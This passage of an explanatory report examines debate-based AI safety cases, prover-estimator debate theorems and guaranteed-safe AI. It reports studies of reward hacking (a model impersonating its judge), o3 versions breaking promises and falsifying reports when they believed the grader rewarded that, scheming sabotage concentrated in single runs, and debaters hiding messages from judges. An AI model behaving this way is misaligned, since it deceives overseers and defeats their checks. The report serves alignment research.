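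*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. It tests whether debate helps a weak judge tell if a stronger model's answer is right, which the sketch requires. On coding and logic problems, debate helped with three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. If the pattern holds more generally, a superhuman critic should easily meet the first condition, but the second would depend on the judge.

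None of these judges faced a model that had trained against them for thousands of rounds, which is the harder test. Kenton and colleagues come closest to it. They compared debate with ordinary training, in which Alice alone tries to satisfy the judge. Without an opponent, Alice learned to cheat, for instance by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did this almost every time, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

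Adding Bob to the game raised Alice's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept it near the peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. But in early experiments Bob won almost every debate because its long critiques persuaded the judge, until the researchers limited their length. They think that players will exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them. They also discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

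These results point in an encouraging direction for the second key claim, but Alice was still wrong too often, about a quarter of the time at its best. Many of those errors were probably just failures to solve hard problems, but the sketch's definition of honesty counts them all as dishonest. Researchers can also check the answers to maths problems, whereas the developer in the sketch needs debate for questions whose answers can't be checked this way.

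### Will the error rate hold once the model is in use?

A model that answers correctly in training may face different questions in deployment, or may have behaved well only because it was in training. Buhl and colleagues deal with both problems by continuing to train the model throughout deployment. As evidence, the developer would show that it has set this up correctly, so that retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy of the model. This evidence does not exist because nobody has built the system, but gathering it would be fairly ordinary engineering.

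The reasoning behind this step comes from Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*. It concerns *regret*, which is how much worse things turn out than if an aligned model had made every decision. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues suggest that a full version of their argument could aim for this limit on total regret:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

- ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can cost compared with the best alternative, assuming that all later decisions are good.
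- k is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions.
- T is the total number of decisions.
- ε′ is the model's error rate at equilibrium.
- O means "at most some constant multiple of" what is in the brackets.

The first term is the loss from adapting. When the work changes, the model does badly until retraining corrects it. This loss grows with the square root of T, so four times as many decisions produce twice the loss. The second term covers mistakes that the debates fail to catch. Retraining cannot remove these, because the model earns a reward for them. They continue at the rate ε′ and each adds a loss of up to ρ, so their total loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

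For example, suppose that a decision can cost at most £1, the delay is 10 decisions, the error rate is 1% and the constant is one:

| Decisions | Limit on cost of adapting | Limit on cost of uncaught errors | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £1,000 | £100 | 11p |
| 1 million | £10,000 | £10,000 | 2p |
| 100 million | £100,000 | £1 million | 1.1p |

The average falls towards 1p per decision and never goes below it. A developer who wants a limit on total harm must therefore reduce ρ or ε′, or stop using the model at some point. Christiano points out that a situation can be very risky even if every decision is low-stakes, because things could get worse in many small steps that people do not understand.

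The formula also provides limited assurance. The proof of the square-root term requires a perfect objective and a convex loss function, roughly one shaped like a single valley. Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect a similar result for them. Buhl and colleagues state the combined limit without deriving it. The limit also concerns totals, and UK AISI acknowledges that continued training works only on average, so any single output could still be dishonest.

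There is now some evidence that a model's honesty can depend on what it thinks its training rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents to give them false beliefs. One copy of each was taught that the automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. Another was taught the reverse. They changed both beliefs together because a well-meaning model taught only about the grader might assume its developers wanted the same thing.

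Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, in a coding task where breaking the promise was the way to succeed. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, so other models may differ.

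This has both advantages and drawbacks for the debate sketch. A model that seeks reward has little reason to forgo it, so it is less likely to be exploration hacking. The sketch is also designed to work whatever the model's motives are, as long as it plays the debate game well. But such a model will adopt whatever wins debates, so its honesty depends on the judge being right and would last only as long as the model believed that the debates counted. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking models to fail where oversight is absent or can no longer influence them, which supports the decision to keep training during use but makes any interruption to that training more dangerous.

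### Can the company live with that error rate?

The agent can affect the outside world only by escaping or through what the company takes out of the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues list three dangers: false research papers, hidden malicious code, and escape. They would rely on expert threat modelling to show that the list is complete. They analyse only the first danger in detail.

Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about the errors that remain, which is that the model may be scheming and may place its errors where the judge cannot catch them. They then argue that effective sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and that the agent cannot take that many in one run. Threat modelling would supply Z, but they give no figure for it. A calculation of the expected number of bad actions would support the second claim.

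Suppose that the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. The expected number of bad actions is 10. If errors are independent, meaning that one bad action doesn't make another more likely, the chance of 30 or more is about one in five million.

But an error rate is only an average. The agent could behave perfectly in two runs out of three and take 30 bad actions in the third. It would still average 10 bad actions per run, exactly 1%, but it would sabotage a third of its papers. With 12-hour runs back to back, the company would get a false paper every day and a half. The average alone guarantees only that the chance of sabotage is at most 10/30, or one third. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require an error rate of 3 in 100 million.

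It is reasonable to assume that errors are independent if they are careless mistakes, but not if the model is scheming. Buhl and colleagues worry that the remaining errors could form a coordinated set of actions. They also say that the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate, which is one reason the company resets the datacentre. But the reset doesn't prevent coordination within a run, which is all that sabotage requires in the example. The developer would need a limit on bad actions that holds in every run. If no run could contain more than 10, for example, sabotage would be impossible. An expected number cannot provide that limit, and retraining in the middle of a run helps only with errors that the debates catch.

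The final check on the paper has a similar weakness. If one debate fails to catch a false paper 10% of the time, five independent debates would all fail only once in 100,000. But repeating the debate doesn't help if the paper contains an error that the judge misses every time.

The agent might also do harm without making any false statements. Pfau describes a model that always gives reasonable answers but systematically steers researchers away from a direction it knows about. Debates about whether each answer is true would not catch this.

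In the forum discussion that UK AISI hosted, one of the sketch's authors called this last key claim the weakest part. The author added that they had underemphasised the risk that the set-up itself might fail, for example because the agent interferes with its own training inside the datacentre. They had spent less time on this part because they hoped to eventually replace it with an argument for high-stakes settings.

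### What the sketch is for

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". It fails in a high-stakes setting, where a few errors can do great harm. The fourth claim is then false by definition, and the third fails because retraining a model after a disaster comes too late. They suggest holding debates on possible actions before the agent takes any of them, and they hope that human judges are less likely to be wrong about the most harmful actions, but they are far from confident in either idea. The low-stakes version could still be valuable if early, carefully contained systems can do the research needed to make later ones safe.

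The alignment team also uses the sketch to find research problems, as it planned in its agenda. According to Pfau, the team wants to fund many attempts at each problem in parallel. For example, an interpretability researcher could look for signs of exploration hacking while a complexity theorist works on the protocol, and neither would have to solve the other's problem first.

The sketch identified five areas for research: better debate protocols, experiments on whether debate works, exploration hacking, high-stakes settings, and how far honest answers lead to safe actions. Buhl and colleagues asked for models built to exploration hack, so that researchers could test countermeasures on them, and Jang and colleagues have since built some. Buhl and colleagues also asked whether training reliably reaches an equilibrium, and Kenton and colleagues now have a first answer for maths. Neither result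 supplies any of the evidence missing from the sketch.

### Filled and empty boxes

Mathematical proof has a much larger role here than in the cyber template or the misuse example. But a theorem about equilibrium doesn't apply to a model that never reaches it, and the claims that connect the theorem to a real model rest mostly on judgment or assumption.

| Claim | Evidence named in the sketch | Label in late 2026 |
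|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can be at equilibrium | A proof | Proved in part, by a later theorem with conditions |
| Debate matches the ideal process M | A proof | Proved in part, by a later theorem with conditions |
| Training has settled | Diminishing returns and reasonable outputs | Measured, for maths problems |
| Training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time | Results for simpler games | Judged |
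| Exploration hacking is the main way to miss the equilibrium | None | Assumed |
| The model is not exploration hacking | An exploration guarantee | Assumed, since no robust method exists |
| Step-by-step argument leads to the truth | Theoretical arguments | Judged |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates | Measured in part, with modest accuracy |
| The simulated judge matches human judges | Tests of its ability to scheme | Assumed until someone builds and tests one |
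| Small changes in probability do not change the answer | None | Assumed |
| The error rate holds during use | Correctly configured retraining | Assumed until someone builds the system |
| Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | Threat modelling | Judged, with no figure yet |
| The agent cannot take Z bad actions in one run | A calculation from the error rate | Proved to be very unlikely only if errors are independent, which is assumed |

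## The theorem behind the debate sketch

The debate sketch relies on a proof that good play between two AI systems with limited computing power leads to correct answers. That proof appeared in June 2025, a month after the sketch, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. Irving, who works at AISI, also co-wrote the sketch. The proof solves a problem that debate research had faced since 2020, but only for some kinds of argument.

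### From unlimited debaters to limited ones

A 2018 proof shows that perfect debaters with unlimited computing power can lead a judge with limited computing power to correct answers. It treats the human judge as a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The proof covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

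Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the idea with an example from code review. One AI, Alice, writes a large change to a program, and another, Bob, looks for flaws. Bob claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing through it. Bob objects to one step of the trace, a call to a software library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. A human can quickly check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

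This works only if Bob can find the faulty step. In 2020 Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues reported experiments in which people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew was wrong even though neither could find the mistake.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. Bob can quickly show that the claim is false by running a test. Alice then divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. To refute this, Bob has to say which interval does, which amounts to searching for the factors. No one knows an efficient way to do this, and the RSA encryption system depends on its being hard.

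*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first released in November 2023) avoided the problem by requiring Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. If solving a task takes T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. But the full argument may be extremely long. In the code example, Alice would have to document every part of the program in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

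The fixed number of human judgements can also be large. Because people disagree, one version of the protocol settles a dispute by sampling many judgements. Its settings, as restated in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), require tens of millions of samples for one dispute, even if errors in the judgements never grow on their way to the conclusion.

### How prover-estimator debate works

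The 2025 protocol goes back to splitting claims, but changes what Bob has to do. Alice is now the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*. Alice first states whether the code is correct, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice receives a small initial reward that depends on how well the two agree. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
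2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims, such as the claims that particular tests show the code working.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, which can depend on the answers to earlier ones.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the current claim and compares that with Bob's earlier figure. Alice gains in proportion to the difference if it is in the direction Alice predicted, and loses by the same amount if it is in the other direction.
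5. Alice picks a sub-claim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces the comparison. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

For example, suppose Bob gives a 30% probability that a function is correct. Alice says this is too low and offers five tests, any three of which would establish the claim. If Bob gives each test an independent 60% chance of being sound, together they imply a probability of about 68%, and Alice gains from the difference of 38 percentage points. To stay consistent, Bob would have to give each test only about 39%. Alice could then put one of the tests to the human judge. If it is sound, Bob's estimate for that test was off by 61 percentage points.

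The stakes increase more than sixteenfold each round in the version used for the theorem. An honest Alice may lose in early rounds while Bob's answers are false but consistent. Once Bob is caught, Alice's gain is meant to outweigh all those losses.

### Why an obfuscating prover fails

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that accompanied the paper, describes a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure it contains bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer probably doesn't know either.

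Suppose the function has ten parts, exactly one of which is faulty, and neither debater knows which. In older recursive debates, Bob had to choose one part to attack and had a one in ten chance of being right. If Alice could force the same kind of choice in three rounds, Bob's chance of being right every time would fall to one in a thousand.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob can say that the function is wrong and that each part has a 90% chance of being correct. These answers are consistent because Bob's later probabilities can depend on the earlier answers. For example, if the first nine parts are correct, Bob gives the tenth a 0% chance.

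Alice now has to say where Bob is wrong. Suppose she picks the first part and says 90% is too low. The part is correct nine times out of ten, in which case she gains 0.1, and faulty one time in ten, in which case she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. It is also zero if she says 90% is too high.

The proof extends this to any strategy Alice might use. It shows that Bob can give probabilities that Alice, on average, cannot tell apart from the truth. To construct them, the proof starts with equal probabilities for all possible answers. If a test built from Alice's abilities can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the true answers, the proof adjusts the probabilities to remove that difference, and repeats this until no such test remains. This takes only a limited number of adjustments, so Bob doesn't need to be too much larger than Alice.

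This argument assumes that Bob can use whatever Alice knows. One commenter on the post asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving replied that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee no longer applies.

### What the theorem states

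The theorem requires honest arguments to meet two conditions, *provability* and *stability*. Provability means that an honest Alice can correctly answer every sub-claim that comes up.

To define stability, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities of the sub-claims, each given the answers to the earlier ones. Let p′₁, p′₂ and so on be any other probabilities that each differ from the originals by less than ε. The split is (ε, ρ)-stable if

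|P(claim holds, using p) − P(claim holds, using p′)| < ρε

where ε is below 1/2 and ρ is below 1. The theorem uses ρ = 1/2, so errors smaller than ε in the sub-claims must change the probability of the main claim by less than half of ε.

Suppose a program works only if all ten of its functions are correct, and all ten are. If Bob gives each function a 99% chance of being correct instead of 100%, the implied probability that the program works falls to about 90%. The argument is unstable because an error of one percentage point per function becomes an error of almost ten in the conclusion. By contrast, if any three of five tests are enough to establish a claim, the same error in each test changes the result by only about 0.001 percentage points.

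The theorem uses n for the length of the question and n^c for the length of the full argument that a human could check. It has two parts:

- *Completeness:* Suppose that provability and stability each hold for a share 1 − γ of questions. Then an honest Alice exists whose expected reward is at least (1 − ε)/n on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, against any Bob.
- *Soundness:* For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob that limits Alice's average reward to at most P/n + η, where P is the share of questions that Alice answers correctly. Bob's size is at most on the order of q·2^(2q)·n·d²/η², counting each use of Alice's abilities as one operation.

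Here η is an error allowance, q is the number of sub-claims per round and d is the number of rounds. In the theorem, d equals log n / log(8/ε) − 1 and q is at most a constant multiple of c(8/ε)^c.

For a question of length 1,000, an honest Alice earns at least about 0.001 per debate. An Alice that is right half the time earns at most about 0.0005 plus η. The honest Alice therefore earns more if η is small enough.

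A second theorem applies this to a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds as well as possible. If provability and stability hold for all but a very small fraction of questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions correctly at every approximate equilibrium of this kind. A 99% guarantee would require ε to be at most 0.25%.

The theorem doesn't show that any Bob of a practical size would be good enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computing needs as comparable to Alice's, but they mean how those needs grow with the length of the question. To reward honesty reliably, η has to be smaller than about 1/n, which makes the limit on Bob's size grow at least as fast as n³. The protocol is then guaranteed to save work only if the full argument is longer than that. With c = 4, ε = 0.1 and a constant of one, the formula allows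 about 164 million sub-claims per round, so the factor 2^(2q) would have almost 100 million digits. This is only an upper limit, and a real Bob might need far less.

### Why stability matters for usefulness

Soundness places no conditions on Alice's argument, because a dishonest Alice will choose whatever argument suits it. The theorem therefore requires stability only for completeness. If stability fails, the risk is that a correct answer goes unrewarded.

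Suppose the program with ten functions is correct, but Bob says it has only a 35% chance of working. Bob can then give each function 90%, because 0.9 to the tenth power is about 35%. Alice picks a function and splits it into ten lines, all of which have to be correct. Bob gives each line 99%, which is consistent with 90% for the function. When a human confirms that one of the lines is correct, Bob's estimate for that line is off by only one percentage point, although his original estimate was off by 65. Alice therefore gets very little reward for telling the truth throughout, and in a larger argument the reward could be too small to make honesty worthwhile.

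This is why Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stability is required for usefulness and not for safety. But the developer still has to notice when stability fails, because the theorem about equilibrium assumes stability, and without it nothing guarantees that the trained Alice is honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose checking Alice's average reward, which at equilibrium should fall below a known threshold if the AIs cannot find suitable arguments. However, a high reward could also mean that Bob is playing badly, so the developer would need separate evidence that Bob has been well trained.

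### Independent evidence

Many important arguments are more like the ten functions than the five tests. A proof, for example, usually fails if any step is wrong. The paper therefore includes a method for making such arguments stable, which replaces each human judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. The method is based on John von Neumann's work on building reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

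If each of the ten functions has five independent tests, and each test has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong about any of the ten is about 0.01%, so the argument is now stable. But each level of voting multiplies the evidence needed by five, so three levels would require 125 independent pieces of evidence for every original judgement.

The method also changes the question from what is true to what most of the evidence supports, and the two can differ. If the same engineer wrote all five tests after misreading the specification, Alice and Bob could debate honestly, the human could judge every test correctly, and the debate would still approve faulty code. This would not violate soundness, which now applies only to the question about the evidence.

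Independence is therefore a safety condition. The formal version requires each piece of evidence to have a very high chance of being right, whatever the other pieces contain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol cannot check this condition and that someone has to establish it by other means, but they leave open how to do so in general.

Even slight dependence is costly. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post by an independent student, applies the standard formula for effective sample size:

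effective number of items = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of pieces of evidence and r is the correlation between the errors of any two.

| Pieces of evidence | Effective number at r = 0.01 | Effective number at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 |

At a correlation of 0.01, no amount of evidence counts for more than 100 independent items. That limit comes from a formula for how much an average varies, and it understates the risk to a majority vote, which depends on rare cases in which many items fail together. If 100 independent items each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority would practically never be wrong. The post uses Cantelli's inequality, a standard limit on the probability of rare events, to find the worst case for correlated items. With the same 1% error rate and a correlation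 of 0.01, the majority could be wrong about once in 2,400 votes, however many items there were.

In the extreme case, all the items share one weakness and fail together. A judge who checked them one at a time would see the same error rate as if they were independent. The post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates, but a dishonest prover could build a clean record before exploiting the weakness.

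### Does this solve obfuscated arguments?

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the post, but did not think it should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title a bit misleading. She had always seen the problem as how to tell an honest argument that is long and delicate from a dishonest one that looks similar. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but this rejects many honest ones too. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 write-up.

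Irving agreed with Barnes's comment and hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to reveal obfuscation. He thought most later experiments had been too weak to detect it. Jacob Pfau, Irving's co-author on the debate sketch, was less ready to agree. He suggested that the result should still change the minds of people who had not realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness. He also asked whether Barnes's concern was that the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, which might be too weak to matter in practice.

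Barnes saw two ways forward. Obfuscated arguments might be rare, either because they are hard to construct or because most of what AI systems know can be supported by short, stable arguments. Alternatively, someone might design a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Experts often would, because they have concepts that let them quickly see whether a step is plausible.

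Pfau thought it was a priority to find out how often stable arguments exist. He proposed asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof hidden from the judge. The answer depends partly on taste, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence about taste. The safety case has the same difficulty, because the company wants the AI to advise on questions such as which experiment to run next.

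### Newer theorems

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, including Jonah Brown-Cohen, October 2026) provides the strongest evidence on this disagreement. It gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a sub-claim to examine further.

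In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so Alice must be lying about at least 17. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie. But if Alice says exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it might be only one in 50.

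Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, and treat stability as equivalent to a limit on that quantity. The sensitivity is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If it is at most S in each of d rounds, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/S^d. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, the probability is at least one in 64, so running about 290 debates would catch a false answer 99% of the time. Checking everything could require almost a million judgements.

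The new protocol improves on the 2025 one, prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to every question, whereas the earlier one holds only on average. Honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Bob also has an explicit strategy of choosing sub-claims at random with calculated weights, while the earlier proof shows only that a good strategy exists.

However, Li and colleagues also prove a limit. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least S, and the protocol can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. To find the right answer reliably, the judge and an honest Bob together then need on the order of S^d judgements. An argument in which all ten sub-claims must be true has a sensitivity of 10, so three rounds would take on the order of 1,000 judgements, as many as there are claims at the bottom. This supports Barnes's view.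 Delicate arguments require many judgements under every protocol of this kind, so cleverer rules would not be enough. Li and colleagues suggest looking for ways to use Bob's own problem-solving ability, or for a less restrictive model of human judgement.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation with a million simple steps. Bob uses 20 bits to point to one step, and the judge reads three more bits to check it, for a total of only 23 bits. But this result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help with obfuscation.

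A correct verdict may also not be enough for safety. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can win honestly while using its choice of wording or numbers to influence the judge about something else. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice reports a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small errors, so Alice can shift each number slightly without losing. These shifts can convey information about an unrelated matter, in an amount that can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent shifts over several rounds, which reduces this particular problem but does not eliminate hidden messages.

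### Has a computer checked the proof?

A computer has checked a proof about debate, but it was for the older protocol. In November 2023, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) announced a version of the main theorem on doubly-efficient debate in Lean 4, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. Irving described the theorem as "fairly simple" and the paper as a baby step, but hoped the work would make later results easier to formalise.

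According to the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof focuses on correctness. The proof confirms that the protocol gives the right answer with the required probability when human judgements are random. It measures running time only by the number of questions put to the source of judgements, and it leaves out memory use. It also uses a slightly different condition on how sensitive the calculation may be, which makes the theorem a little stronger.

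The paper on prover-estimator debate presents no Lean proof of its theorem. Its acknowledgements thank Lean for refusing to accept Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions, which suggests that he used it while working on the theorem. A full Lean proof would be useful because the safety case depends on a long argument with many parameters. But it would only confirm that the conclusion follows from the conditions, and the developer would still have to show that the conditions hold for a real model.

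### Judges and training

The theorem assumes that human judgements are correct or, in the voting method, that their errors are independent. One commenter on the 2025 post asked about judges who always find negative-sounding claims improbable, a bias Alice could exploit through its choice of wording. Irving replied that such a bias can cause trouble even without the debate protocol, because a process that examined every branch of the argument would also give wrong answers. He thought a better protocol might cope with some kinds of systematic error, but called the issue a big one that needs more work.

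The theorem also doesn't give a practical way to train a neural network to an equilibrium. The procedure that constructs Bob in the proof "cannot be run", as Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers, and the developer needs debate because it doesn't know them.

In practice, the developer would train both debaters and hope that Bob learned to play well enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always faces a strong opponent. Guan and Hou tried this in *When Debate Fails* (2026) with a one-billion-parameter model. They updated Bob five times as often as Alice, and the debaters settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies. A result from such a small model is weak evidence about more capable ones, but the theorem gives no assurance that they would do better.

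## Guaranteed-safe AI: world models, specifications and verifiers

The debate theorem concerns how a developer trains a model, and it offers no assurance if the training goes badly. In guaranteed-safe AI, a developer can treat the model as a black box, provided there is a mathematical guarantee about what its actions will do in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced the name for several research programmes that were converging on this idea. The paper presents the approach as a demanding kind of safety case that produces a number outsiders can check.

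### The three parts

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The *world model* describes how the water level changes. Rivers and rain add at most 20 cm an hour, and fully open gates remove 30 cm an hour. The *specification* is that the water never goes over the wall. The AI reads the water level every hour, and the *verifier* checks that the AI always opens the gates fully when the water is within a metre of the top.

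The proof is short. Between two readings the water can rise by at most 20 cm, so it is still at least 80 cm below the top when the gates open, and after that it falls by at least 10 cm an hour. The verifier can check this without information about how the AI makes its decisions. If a storm adds 40 cm an hour, the proof is still valid, but the world model no longer describes the dam, and the water could go over the wall about seven hours after the last reading at which the gates were shut.

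Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal definition:

- A policy π gives the probability of each action, based on what the AI has observed and done so far.
- A world model m takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the dam never overflows.
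- A verifier V computes or estimates that score, and may return a range.

The system qualifies if the verifier's answer falls within a permissible range. The world model returns a set of distributions because the odds of some risks are unknown. Meteorologists may know the odds of heavy rain, for example, but nobody knows the odds that an operator will ignore an alarm. The score has an upper limit so that the AI can fully satisfy the specification and then has no reason to try for a higher score.

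The definition sets two further conditions. The specification should reflect the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and should overestimate the danger where it cannot be exact. Meeting the second condition is as hard as establishing the side-claim in AISI's templates that no risk has been left out.

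### Levels of rigour

For each part, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Options with the same rank in different parts are not necessarily equally rigorous.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
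| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, checked against models people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Tests that fill in a template at random |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
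| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting with the most worrying inputs |
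| 8 | – | – | The same, with a formula for how much remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For systems that deal with the economy or the public, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write most of the model, perhaps as programs that experts can read. Making these programs accurate is the hard part. Deriving everything from physics would take enormous computing power, and even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. A single system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a looser one of its users.

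Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. On this scale, the hacking tasks in AISI's cyber template are at about level 2, since they are a standard set of tests that evaluators can run on different models. Level 10 is rarely necessary for formal proofs, because people can rely on a proof checker instead of following the proof themselves. The checker may be only a few hundred lines of code.

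### Guarantees short of proof

A proof that the specification always holds is the strongest result, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker ones. The verifier might prove that the chance of failure is at most one in a million, or report how much of the problem it has covered. Suppose a system has a million equally likely inputs and the verifier has checked 990,000 without finding a failure. The chance that a random input causes a failure is then at most 1%. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker, who would look for a failure among the other 10,000.

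The weakest kind of guarantee is asymptotic. The estimate approaches the right answer as the verifier gets more computing power, but nobody knows how close it is at any given moment. AISI uses "asymptotic guarantee" differently, for a claim that holds once a model's training has converged. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar possibility, a proof that the AI system itself will approach its specification with more data or computing power. In either sense, the developer still has to show that the process has gone far enough.

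Every guarantee also depends on the world model being right. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe relative to it should be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With a 0.1% chance of error per step, the chance of no error is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Reaching 99.9% over 1,000 steps would require an error chance of about one in a million per step, and somebody has to estimate that chance without a proof. A developer can reduce the problem by verifying the system for a short period, then switching to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Dalrymple and colleagues add that some systems need a trustworthy backup, since switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe.

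### The case against relying on tests

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI think tests are useful but cannot provide enough confidence. A red team can miss a serious flaw, and someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without the trigger. OpenAI had people test ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Relying on tests also means assuming that the future will resemble the test conditions. That assumption fails if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, or if the model changes the world around it.

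Testing also takes too long to establish very low failure rates. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. Even this overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit for AI was a one in ten million chance of disaster per year. Supporting that limit with the same confidence by observation alone would take about 30 million disaster-free years of operation, added up across all copies of the system.

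Engineering offers a precedent for closing such a gap with theory. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But engineers also learned from decades of collapsed bridges, which would be an undesirable way to learn about AI catastrophes.

Rival companies or countries can also check a proof without trusting whoever produced it, much as inspections made nuclear treaties possible. Once researchers have a good specification and verifier, checking another system against them may take little work, whereas a developer has to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new model.

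### Doubts about world models and specifications

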